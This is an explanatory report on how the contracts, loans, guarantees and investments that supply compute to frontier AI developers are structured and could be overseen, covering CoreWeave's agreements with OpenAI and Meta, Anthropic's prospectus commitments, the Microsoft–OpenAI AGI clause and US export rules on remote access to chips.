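# Overseeing the deals that supply computing power to frontier AI developers: contracts, investment packages and step-by-step approvals

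## What is a frontier compute arrangement, and at what levels can it be overseen?

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training a model and operating it for customers both take compute, meaning chips and the data-centre capacity to run them. The largest cloud companies can pay for compute from their own resources, but the younger developers now need more than they can fund themselves. According to *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a statement by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, these developers have fast-rising revenue but often lack the balance sheets and long credit records needed to finance a data centre alone. They therefore draw on the money and credit of other firms, including the firms that sell them the chips. A compute arrangement is the whole set of contracts, loans, guarantees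 and investments through which a frontier developer obtains compute.

Outsiders can oversee a frontier compute arrangement at three levels. They can check that the parties comply with each contract, judge the linked investments and purchases as one transaction, or require approval before the next defined block of capacity goes ahead.

The industry measures these projects in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. One gigawatt would supply roughly 750,000 American homes, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026). Power is only an indirect measure of computing capacity, because each new generation of chips does more computing with the same power, and a data-centre building can outlast several generations of chips.

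### Who passes what to whom

The developer's main contribution is a promise to pay. It signs a lease or cloud contract that runs for years, often on take-or-pay terms, under which it owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. How firm the promise is depends on the contract's detailed terms. In *GPU infrastructure*, a briefing on these deals by the law firm Clifford Chance, the partner Patrice Navarro warns that service credits (deductions a customer may make when the service falls short) can weaken a commitment that looks robust. He adds that most of these contracts are too new to have a market standard.

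On the other side stand a cloud provider, which holds chips and rents out their use, and a data-centre owner, which supplies land, a grid connection, permits and a building. Behind them are lenders: banks, insurers and private-credit funds. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how the loans work in one case, Anthropic's lease of more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A company that exists only for this deal, a special purpose vehicle, borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can claim the racks if the rent stops. The lenders do not hand over the whole sum at once. They release it in about 16 instalments as the racks arrive, so that the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment behind it. An instalment of money, shares or permitted chips that someone releases only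 when its condition is met is a tranche. (Bankers also use the word for classes of debt with different rights to repayment.)

The chip supplier increasingly provides money or credit as well as chips. It may buy shares in the developer or the cloud provider, or guarantee part of their debts. In the TPU deal, Broadcom, which gains when more TPU systems go into service, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Most of this debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Epoch AI notes that the gap overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the holders of the unguaranteed debt are also repaid last.

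Some guarantees cover missed payments. Others, called residual value guarantees, cover the value of the asset. If the tenant leaves, the owner first tries to relet or sell the asset, and the guarantor pays only the shortfall against an agreed value. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares this to the structure behind a car lease. Nvidia's promise of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's planned site in Ohio includes a residual value guarantee. A guarantor usually wants something in return, often shares. Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf, the owner of one of Anthropic's sites, for supporting the lease there. A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price once stated conditions are met.

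Circular financing usually refers to a supplier investing in a customer, or extending credit to it, when the customer then buys from that supplier. Nvidia rejects the label for the Ohio guarantee, arguing that OpenAI will pay the lease. That seems to answer a narrower charge than the one critics make, since backing a customer with the supplier's own credit arguably fits the definition whoever pays the rent. Defenders of circular financing, according to Capacity's *What is circular financing in AI infrastructure* (2026), see it as a normal way to secure supply when chips are scarce and building is expensive. Capacity itself considers the practice not inherently unsound, but says it concentrates risk that is hard to detect through ordinary balance-sheet analysis, because a cloud provider's revenue, debt and share capital may all trace back to the same few firms.

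Governments supply what no private party can: export licences, permits and sometimes land. The Ohio campus stands partly on a former uranium-enrichment site that the US Department of Energy owns, and the Commerce and Energy secretaries were closely involved in the project, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*.

Announcements of such deals mix several stages of commitment. The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* described a possible guarantee for a 460-megawatt site while Nvidia was still in talks and nothing had been signed. A letter of intent goes further by stating planned terms, but it usually does not oblige the parties to complete the deal. Even a signed contract may come years before working machines. The cloud provider Nebius has contracted for more than 4 GW of power and, per Capacity,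 aims to have at most 1 GW of it connected by the end of 2026. An overseer who counts announced gigawatts will therefore get a very different number from one who counts running chips.

### Why compute is a possible point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for governing AI through its hardware. AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data or a published algorithm at almost no cost, but compute requires physical hardware. The paper's argument rests on four properties of compute that follow from its physical nature or from how the industry makes chips.

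Compute is detectable because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips in one place, with the power and cooling to match. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. The Ohio campus alone is planned to have eighty times that 100-megawatt threshold. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same moment. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. Its supply is also concentrated in a few firms. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics chips was above 90% when the paper came out, but that figure excludes other kinds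 of chips, such as the TPUs that Anthropic now leases by the gigawatt, which a rule that worked only through Nvidia would miss.

The 2024 paper argues that these properties could help a government better see who is able to build advanced systems, influence who gets the means to build them, and enforce rules by withholding those means. Its authors disagreed about which of these uses would be desirable, and they listed serious objections. A government that finds a data centre still needs reports from the owner to learn what runs inside it, and those reports raise problems of privacy and commercial secrecy. Some narrow but dangerous models need little compute. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle or to develop other sources, and they give a great deal of power to whoever runs them.

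Progress in algorithms is probably the most awkward objection, because it gets stronger over time. If developers learn to reach a dangerous capability with less compute, fewer of the relevant projects will need large data centres. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) acknowledges this problem but adds that finding better algorithms can itself take a lot of compute, so a limit on compute may slow that progress too. Neither point much weakens the case for watching the largest projects, where a frontier developer contracts for gigawatts of capacity at a time.

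The 2024 argument concerns hardware, but overseers can also intervene earlier, when a compute arrangement exists only as contracts. OpenAI signed its Ohio lease in August 2026, and the first 800 megawatts there are due in 2028, so for two years the contracts are the main thing to oversee. They name the parties, quantities and dates, which makes them easy to measure against, but they are confidential and therefore harder to detect than a building the size of several football pitches.

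### Three questions for an overseer

Overseeing contract compliance means checking whether the parties kept their agreement. The overseer can be the other party, a lender, a court or a regulator. They take the terms as given and check payments, deliveries, permitted uses and any public rules written into the contract. Most of this work happens after signature, and much of it only after something has gone wrong. A contract may be bad for the public even if everyone fulfils it exactly, and compliance checks cannot detect that.

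In package review, the overseer treats linked investments and purchases as a single transaction and asks whether the combined deal is acceptable. A share purchase and a chip order, both at fair prices, may each look ordinary, and the concern may lie only in one depending on the other. Lenders already have to read contracts this way. Clifford Chance advises them to examine a customer contract together with the upstream supply contracts, since its value depends on them. A competition authority or a securities regulator would need the same set of documents and would normally review them once, around the time of signing.

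Under increment approval, a body must decide in advance whether each further block of computing capacity may go ahead. Each block, or increment, is a defined amount, such as one gigawatt or a stated number of chips. Because the body decides on every increment separately, it can use what it has learned from the last one. It might demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a related proposal, in which access to the newest chips would depend on joining a regulation scheme for frontier AI rather than on a new decision for each block of capacity.

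This division is an analytical one that no statute sets out, and in practice the levels overlap. For example, the lenders who release money for Anthropic's racks in 16 instalments check compliance with a loan agreement, which also gives them some control over whether the next batch of chips is funded. They check the collateral and do not assess what the models trained on the chips can do.

### An invented example: 5 GW in five steps

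To compare the levels, suppose a developer agrees to take 5 GW of capacity in five steps of 1 GW. Each step costs the developer $50 billion, of which $35 billion goes to the chip supplier. At each step, the supplier buys $10 billion of the developer's shares. Take-or-pay terms cover 80% of the developer's payments. The figures are illustrative and exclude interest, running costs and inflation.

| | Each step | All five steps |
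|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1 GW | 5 GW |
| Developer pays in total | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| of which to the chip supplier | $35 billion | $175 billion |
| of which to others (land, building, power, cooling) | $15 billion | $75 billion |
| Take-or-pay part of the total | $40 billion | $200 billion |
| Supplier buys developer's shares | $10 billion | $50 billion |

The supplier thus lays out $10 billion for every $35 billion it takes in, and the developer has to find the other $40 billion of each step from customers, lenders and other shareholders. (That this equals the take-or-pay part is a coincidence of the numbers.)

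Before the third step, someone checking contract compliance would ask whether the developer paid for the first two gigawatts and whether the supplier delivered them. A package reviewer would ask whether one company should sell the developer $175 billion of equipment and also buy $50 billion of its shares. Someone deciding on increment approval would ask whether a third gigawatt should start, given what the developer's models can do by then. How much a refusal would cost the developer depends on when the take-or-pay duty begins. If it binds for all five steps from signing, a refusal that ends the programme after step two leaves the developer owing $120 billion for capacity it will never use. If it begins separately with each step, the developer owes nothing under that clause for the steps that never start.

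The prices in the example follow Nvidia's *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), in which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, with about $35 billion of that going to Nvidia. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* reports that he repeated the $50 billion figure in October 2026 while presenting a product meant to spare data-centre operators costly delays, so he had some reason to stress the expense. 許's *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！* reports a similar estimate from the brokerage Bernstein of $47 billion, including $32 billion for the racks. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) reports a much lower figure from Bloomberg, which put the total for a site in Texas at about $30 billion, including $17.1 billion for chips and servers. The example is therefore towards the expensive end and should not be used to support conclusions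 that depend on the exact price.

### What the oversight is for

People who want more oversight of these arrangements want it for different reasons, and the reasons call for different evidence.

Safety concerns what the developer's models could do if misused or out of control, and the relevant evidence is about models. Competition concerns whether a supplier's investment shuts out rival chips or rival developers. An authority would look at terms such as exclusive supply, which Nvidia obtained for the first part of the Ohio site. National security, in the sense of keeping advanced chips from rival states, depends on where the chips go and how powerful they are. United States export rules measure that power as total processing performance (TPP).

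Investors need honest accounts to see how much of a supplier's revenue comes from customers it has financed and who really carries the debt. Even a lawful structure can make this hard to see. In 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint venture for a 2 GW site in Louisiana with more than $27 billion of debt, and Clifford Chance explains how the terms allowed Meta to keep the asset off its balance sheet. A wider concern is financial stability, because losses at one firm can spread to others. According to Capacity, the 2026 annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, named circular financing among the three biggest risks to global financial stability.

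A tool that serves one of these aims may do nothing for another. In the invented example, requiring the supplier to publish its share purchases next to its sales would help investors considerably but wouldn't show how dangerous any model is. Banning the share purchases might satisfy a competition authority, but all 5 GW could still go ahead with money from other sources. The aims can also conflict. A safety rule that required approval for each gigawatt would entrench the richest developers if no others could afford the process.

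For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% in a day in July 2026 on news that it might guarantee as much as $250 billion in the Ohio deal. The parties then cut the guarantee to at most $105 billion, which reduced Nvidia's financial risk but did not change the amount of capacity planned for OpenAI.

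## What does enforcing the contract control?

Enforcing a contract protects only the interests that its clauses mention, which limits what this level of oversight can do. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, signed a *Master Services Agreement* for compute with OpenAI in May 2025 and filed a redacted copy with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where anyone can read it. CoreWeave (2025) announced that its deals with OpenAI were worth up to about $22.4 billion by September of that year. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from December 2023, covers the same subjects on different terms, and the differences show what a customer can bargain for.

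### Delivery, payment and termination

The OpenAI agreement is a framework under which each purchase has its own order form. The form sets the capacity, price and payment terms, and prevails if it conflicts with the main agreement. Rules on delivery and acceptance (the customer's confirmation that the machines work as agreed) normally belong in these forms, which the parties keep confidential. CoreWeave (2025) disclosed in its SEC notice of one order that OpenAI would pay up to about $6.5 billion through May 2031, subject to termination and to "delivery and availability of service requirements". OpenAI is therefore the party that can object to late or faulty delivery, and it would probably owe less as a result.

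Some of Anthropic's contracts have more explicit delivery terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The cloud provider Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, and Anthropic can leave the contract if Nscale misses its delivery or availability targets. Anthropic's deal with another provider, Lambda, is worth about $41.3 billion, and either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a building in time.

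A take-or-pay clause is for the supplier to invoke. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay any shortfall. If it had spent only $80 billion by then, it would owe Amazon another $30 billion.

CoreWeave can charge OpenAI interest on overdue fees and, after giving notice, cut off the service. OpenAI may not withhold payment to offset other claims. It must also warn CoreWeave in writing if it expects to be unable to pay its fees at any time in the next four months. Investors and financial regulators would want that warning too, but under the clause OpenAI has to give it only to CoreWeave.

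Either party can terminate if the other becomes insolvent or fails to fix a material breach within a set number of days, which the filed copy omits. If CoreWeave terminates, it may resell the servers reserved for OpenAI, and the proceeds reduce what OpenAI owes. CoreWeave must make its best efforts to find buyers, and if OpenAI thinks it isn't trying hard enough, the two chief executives have to work out what is required. CoreWeave also has to keep the service running for a transition period, so termination doesn't cut off computing immediately. The filing omits the length of that period and one of the conditions that apply after non-payment.

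### Use, inspection and suspension

The most important clause for safety covers acceptable use, the provider's rules about what customers may do with its machines. OpenAI has to follow CoreWeave's policy, but if it breaks the policy or uses the service unlawfully, CoreWeave's only remedy is an indemnity, under which OpenAI covers the cost of claims that others bring against CoreWeave. Under the agreement, CoreWeave "shall not have the right to terminate" over such use. The indemnity has no upper limit, but it pays nothing if nobody brings a claim over the misuse.

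The Meta contract is stricter than OpenAI's. Any use that violates the policy is a breach of contract, and CoreWeave can terminate for a material breach that Meta fails to cure. Neither company has explained why OpenAI got more lenient terms. One plausible reason is that both sides want a contract that is hard to end, since the developer runs its business on rented machines and the provider borrows against the rent.

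CoreWeave would in any case struggle to discover a violation by OpenAI. It may look at OpenAI's data only where the law compels it to, and it has no right to check whether the data complies with the law. It may collect statistics on its own performance, including how much of the capacity is in use, but these must not reveal anything confidential about OpenAI. CoreWeave could therefore see that thousands of chips were busy, but not what OpenAI was training on them. The contract's main text gives neither party a general right to audit the other, though OpenAI can ask about CoreWeave's security standards and test its systems for weaknesses, provided it shares the results.

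Lenders may be able to watch more closely. Clifford Chance describes financings with live monitoring of service levels, which tracks whether the service earns its fees. Poor performance can entitle the lender to stop funding further purchases or demand early repayment.

CoreWeave can suspend OpenAI's service only because of non-payment, agreed outages, events beyond its control, certain security requests from OpenAI, a court or law-enforcement order, or a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave. It must tell OpenAI at once and restore the service as soon as it reasonably can. If the suspension follows a court or law-enforcement order, CoreWeave must also help OpenAI contest the order if asked. Under its contract with Meta, CoreWeave can limit service in its "sole discretion" to protect the security of its network.

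A public body can use the contract's regulatory ground for suspension without being a party to the contract. A regulator with legal power over CoreWeave could order it to switch off a customer such as OpenAI, and CoreWeave could obey without breaching the contract. OpenAI would normally stop paying for the suspended service, unless its own breach was the sole cause of the suspension. Much of the loss would then fall on CoreWeave and its lenders even though they had done nothing wrong, which would give them a reason to oppose the order.

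### New laws, new owners and rival suppliers

The OpenAI agreement covers "government actions or restrictions" in its force majeure clause, not in a separate clause for a change in the law. The force majeure clause excuses a party when an unforeseeable event beyond its control prevents it from performing. If the interruption lasts 30 days, OpenAI may cancel the affected order and recover money it has prepaid.

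The clause applies more clearly to some new rules than to others. CoreWeave could have trouble calling a law unforeseeable if legislators had debated it for years. The clause also does not excuse OpenAI from paying for services that CoreWeave performs. If a new rule stopped OpenAI from training a model but left CoreWeave free to supply the machines, OpenAI would probably still owe the fees. Any system of step-by-step approval has to deal with this problem.

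A change-of-control clause applies when one of the parties gets a new owner. Meta and CoreWeave can each end their contract if a direct competitor takes over the other. The public parts of the OpenAI agreement are more permissive. Either side may transfer the whole contract in a merger or a sale of the business, and OpenAI may not unreasonably refuse consent to a change of control. These clauses protect each party from an unwelcome partner, but they do not require anyone to consider whether the new owner is good for competition or national security.

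An exclusivity clause bars one party from dealing with others. The other party can sue to enforce it, but more often uses the threat of suing in a negotiation. Microsoft had exclusive rights over parts of OpenAI's business for years. OpenAI then announced plans to buy 2 GW of capacity on Amazon's own Trainium chips, while Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. Instead, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI may now serve its products through any cloud provider, although they will still appear first on Microsoft's Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them.

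### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's commitments show how firm such promises have become. Two versions of its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, give different figures. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* carries a September 2026 Reuters report on a confidential version, and Anthropic filed the public version, known as an S-1, on 26 October. The table compares the five largest suppliers that appear in both versions, with the exit terms as Tom's Hardware reported them.

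| Supplier | Confidential prospectus | Public S-1 | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google fails to cure a material breach |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon fails to cure a material breach |
| Microsoft | At least $31.4 billion | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | If Microsoft fails to cure a material breach, or for tranches it does not deliver |
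| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year leases, some starting in 2026 and more from 2027 | Only on default |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

In the confidential version, Anthropic told investors that it expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners, and that about 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The reported amounts match both figures. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom account for $413.7 billion, which is 80% of the $518.2 billion total after adding $84.5 billion for xAI and $20 billion for the chip designer AMD. However, the xAI figure is a maximum, so actual spending could fall below the stated minimum.

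The October S-1 leaves blank the total commitment, the table of contractual obligations and third-quarter revenue. Companies often fill in such blanks in later amendments. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, part of the spending falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

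Journalists have filled the gap with totals that measure different things. Bloomberg counted $417 billion of commitments made since the end of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Fortune gave a range of $542 billion to $567 billion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Tom's Hardware reached $782 billion to $807 billion by adding up every deal named in the S-1, including $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic only estimates it will pay for future TPU capacity. MarketWatch also arrived at $807 billion. The higher totals help show the scale of Anthropic's plans, but they greatly overstate what a court would order it to pay.

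The xAI contracts show how far a deal's headline value can differ from the payments due if it ends early. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The parties have since amended the contracts several times. According to the S-1, payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. If either side gave notice at the earliest date, the contracts would end in late April and late June 2027, and payments from December onwards would total less than $22 billion, a small part of the $120.5 billion headline figure.

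In November, an unconfirmed account of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts claimed that the xAI contract would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Anthropic amended its prospectus on 10 November but kept the same exit terms, and a week later Infobae knew of no cancellation notice.

### The clause about artificial general intelligence

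The clauses so far depend on events a judge can check fairly easily, such as a missed payment or a rack that never arrived. Microsoft and OpenAI tried to make rights depend on how capable OpenAI's technology became, agreeing that important Microsoft rights would end when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through public statements and press reports.

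When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two companies with billions of dollars at stake could argue about every part of that definition, though it may be adequate for a mission statement. Their interests conflict because Microsoft gains if AGI arrives late, while OpenAI gains if it can declare AGI early.

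Under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. An accountant can apply this test much more easily than the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it measures commercial success, and an extremely dangerous system could earn little.

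In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until then Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to offering OpenAI's models through a programming interface on Azure. Its rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged.

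Two months later the two companies dropped the idea. Under the April 2026 amendment, OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI published the same terms. Neither company said that the AGI clause had been removed, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft both interpreted the new wording that way, and it is hard to see what a declaration of AGI would still change.

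The history shows that a contract's terms can depend on capability and that the contract can name independent experts to settle the facts. Anyone designing increment approval could borrow the expert panel. The precedent is limited, though, because the clause governed only who could profit from the technology and never required OpenAI to stop training or use less compute. The two companies also removed the clause by agreement about six months after creating the panel.

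### Gaps in the contract, and who fills them

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what should happen in every situation. Some gaps exist because nobody foresaw the situation, and others because a court could not verify the relevant fact, as with the charter's definition of AGI. Oliver Hart, working with Sanford Grossman and John Moore, argued that the key issue is then who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Normally this is the owner of the asset.

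CoreWeave owns its servers, but its contract with OpenAI bars it from inspecting the work, reselling the machines reserved for OpenAI, or stopping the service because it dislikes a project. OpenAI therefore decides what to train, within the law. Enforcing the contract more strictly would not change this, because the contract gives OpenAI that right.

The related problem of hold-up arises when one party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship. Suppose an owner spends $10 billion on a data centre designed for one developer, which has informally agreed to pay rent worth $12 billion. The next-best tenant would pay only $7 billion. Once the building is finished, the developer can demand a discount, and the owner is better off accepting any rent above $7 billion than losing the tenant. But the owner loses money on the project if the rent is below $10 billion. An owner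 who expects this will not build without a firm commitment.

Take-or-pay terms are a sensible response to that danger, and they explain why so many of Anthropic's contracts are nearly impossible to cancel. The developer also needs protection, because once its customers depend on a service, it cannot easily replace the machines behind it. Anthropic warns investors that suppliers might leave its compute "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". The xAI contract leaves it more exposed than the others, because the supplier also develops competing models and has the same right to leave on 90 days' notice.

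A long, rigid contract lowers the risk of hold-up, but it also commits the parties to a forecast of demand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that being wrong by a year about the growth of demand could bankrupt a company that bought too much compute. If a customer faced bankruptcy, Amazon could demand its full minimum payment, but it might recover more by accepting less and keeping the customer in business. Terms that look fixed in a prospectus may therefore be renegotiated when a developer is in serious financial trouble, and the developer and its creditors would be the ones negotiating.

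### People outside the contract

New York law governs both CoreWeave agreements. Under that law, an outsider can generally sue on a contract only if the parties intended the contract to benefit that outsider, and neither agreement gives members of the public such a right. Someone harmed by a model therefore cannot sue to enforce CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy simply because OpenAI's compliance would have helped them, though they may be able to sue the model's developer under other law.

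Outsiders often don't know the terms of these contracts. Even the existence of CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI is confidential under its terms, and CoreWeave needs OpenAI's consent to file those terms with the SEC, though OpenAI may not unreasonably refuse. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors found, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, that a CoreWeave deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings. Anthropic's early terms with xAI became public in SpaceX's prospectus, months before Anthropic published its own prospectus.

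Even a reader with a copy of the contract cannot be sure it is current. A CoreWeave loan document reproduced by Boardroom Alpha mentions an amendment to a March 2025 OpenAI agreement, but the amendment's date is blacked out. Clifford Chance reports that parties and banks now revise contract terms "in real time" so that the banks can lend against them. A party can also choose not to enforce its rights. Under the OpenAI agreement, not enforcing a right does not waive it, so CoreWeave could overlook a breach to keep a large customer happy and still rely on the clause later.

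A harder problem arises when both parties gain from something that harms other people. For example, a new data centre can require grid upgrades and new power plants, and if other customers share the cost, the developer and its supplier both benefit from a deal that raises other people's bills. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to explain or reform their rules for connecting large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centres need, but it is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing ones. International Business Times UK points out that the federal inquiry does not show that Anthropic has raised anyone's bills. The example shows only why a supplier has little reason to object on the public's behalf. A supplier also has little reason to object to a dangerous training run if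 the developer pays on time.

### Why contracts are still worth enforcing

Supporters of this level can fairly reply that contracts are already binding, while a new licensing law might take years to pass. Their terms are also specific. OpenAI has 72 hours to report a security incident that affects CoreWeave's systems, and a party that invokes force majeure must give notice within 24 hours. A supplier that isn't paid can cut off service under the contract's own procedure, without waiting for new legislation. Few public agencies have comparable power over a frontier developer, or staff who know the machines as well as the supplier's staff do.

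This reply is convincing for payment, delivery and security, where at least one party loses money if the other breaks its promise. It is much less convincing for model safety. In the OpenAI agreement, CoreWeave is not allowed to look at what OpenAI does with the machines and cannot terminate even for unlawful use. Other parties could agree to different terms, as the Meta contract shows. A lender or government could ask for an audit right, or for termination over serious misuse, before providing money or a permit the parties need.

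Public rules also give a supplier its own reasons to enforce a clause. OpenAI promises CoreWeave that it complies with US sanctions and will not pass on the service in violation of them. CoreWeave must also obey the law, so it risks legal penalties if it ignores a breach.

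## Can suppliers and lenders enforce public rules through their contracts?

A supplier has more reason to ask what its customer is doing if a regulator will hold the supplier responsible. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this incentive for frontier AI. Governments would legally require compute providers, the firms that run data centres and make their computing power available, to check their largest customers and act against those that break the rules. Similarly, banks must already verify their customers and keep records of payments, and airlines must refuse boarding to some passengers.

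Under the proposal, providers would secure models and data against theft and record how much compute each large customer uses. They would also verify who the customer is and whether its reports to the government are true. Finally, they would restrict or cut off compute for customers that broke the rules, for instance by training a model without a required licence.

Heim and colleagues think most of this is technically feasible. Billing records and basic hardware data probably let a provider estimate how much computing a job used and whether the job was training a model or running one. This information does not show what data the developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. To confirm either, a provider would need the customer's code and data, or better versions of "confidential computing", which could let a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest.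 So a provider could probably tell that a customer was training a very large model, but not whether the model was dangerous.

CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI allows for such duties, since it lets CoreWeave look at OpenAI's data when the law requires it to. The proposal also covers developers that own their data centres, because otherwise a company could avoid the checks by calling its usage internal.

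### What became law

The paper used President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 as its case study. The order directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. A California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a frontier-scale model, and to be able to shut down that customer's machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

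The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export law, has since adopted part of the idea, though for national security rather than model safety. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out further checks for the firms that manufacture and package chips. A year later, BIS (2026) published conditions in the Federal Register for licensing some chip sales to China. The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent third party in the United States must test the chips' performance so that the government need not rely on the seller's figures.

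### The remote-access rule of November 2026

American companies have generally needed a licence to sell advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in other countries. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models this way. BIS had already warned suppliers about the practice. From May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it treated supplying a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use.

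On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it took effect on 19 November. An interim final rule binds companies while the agency is still taking comments.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group.

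To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At that rating, a customer exceeds the 12,000,000 limit with its 758th H100. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's figure of about 750. Far fewer chips are needed with newer hardware. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that four racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips exceed the limit.

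At 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt, a tiny fraction of the gigawatts that frontier developers contract for. However, the limit applies only to capacity that restricted companies can use, so a data centre of any size can serve other customers without reaching it.

The rule adds up a customer's capacity across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting that capacity between buildings. Data centres are linked if they share resources and workloads as a single pool, whether the connection is physical or digital.

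Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the supplier's "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, not just certainty. To show that it lacks this knowledge, a supplier "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data centre's own customer checks, which must cover who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

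The supplier may also have to check whom the data centre's customers serve. Holland & Knight point out that the rule applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Checking the customer's ownership would not reveal this, so someone has to ask what the computing is for.

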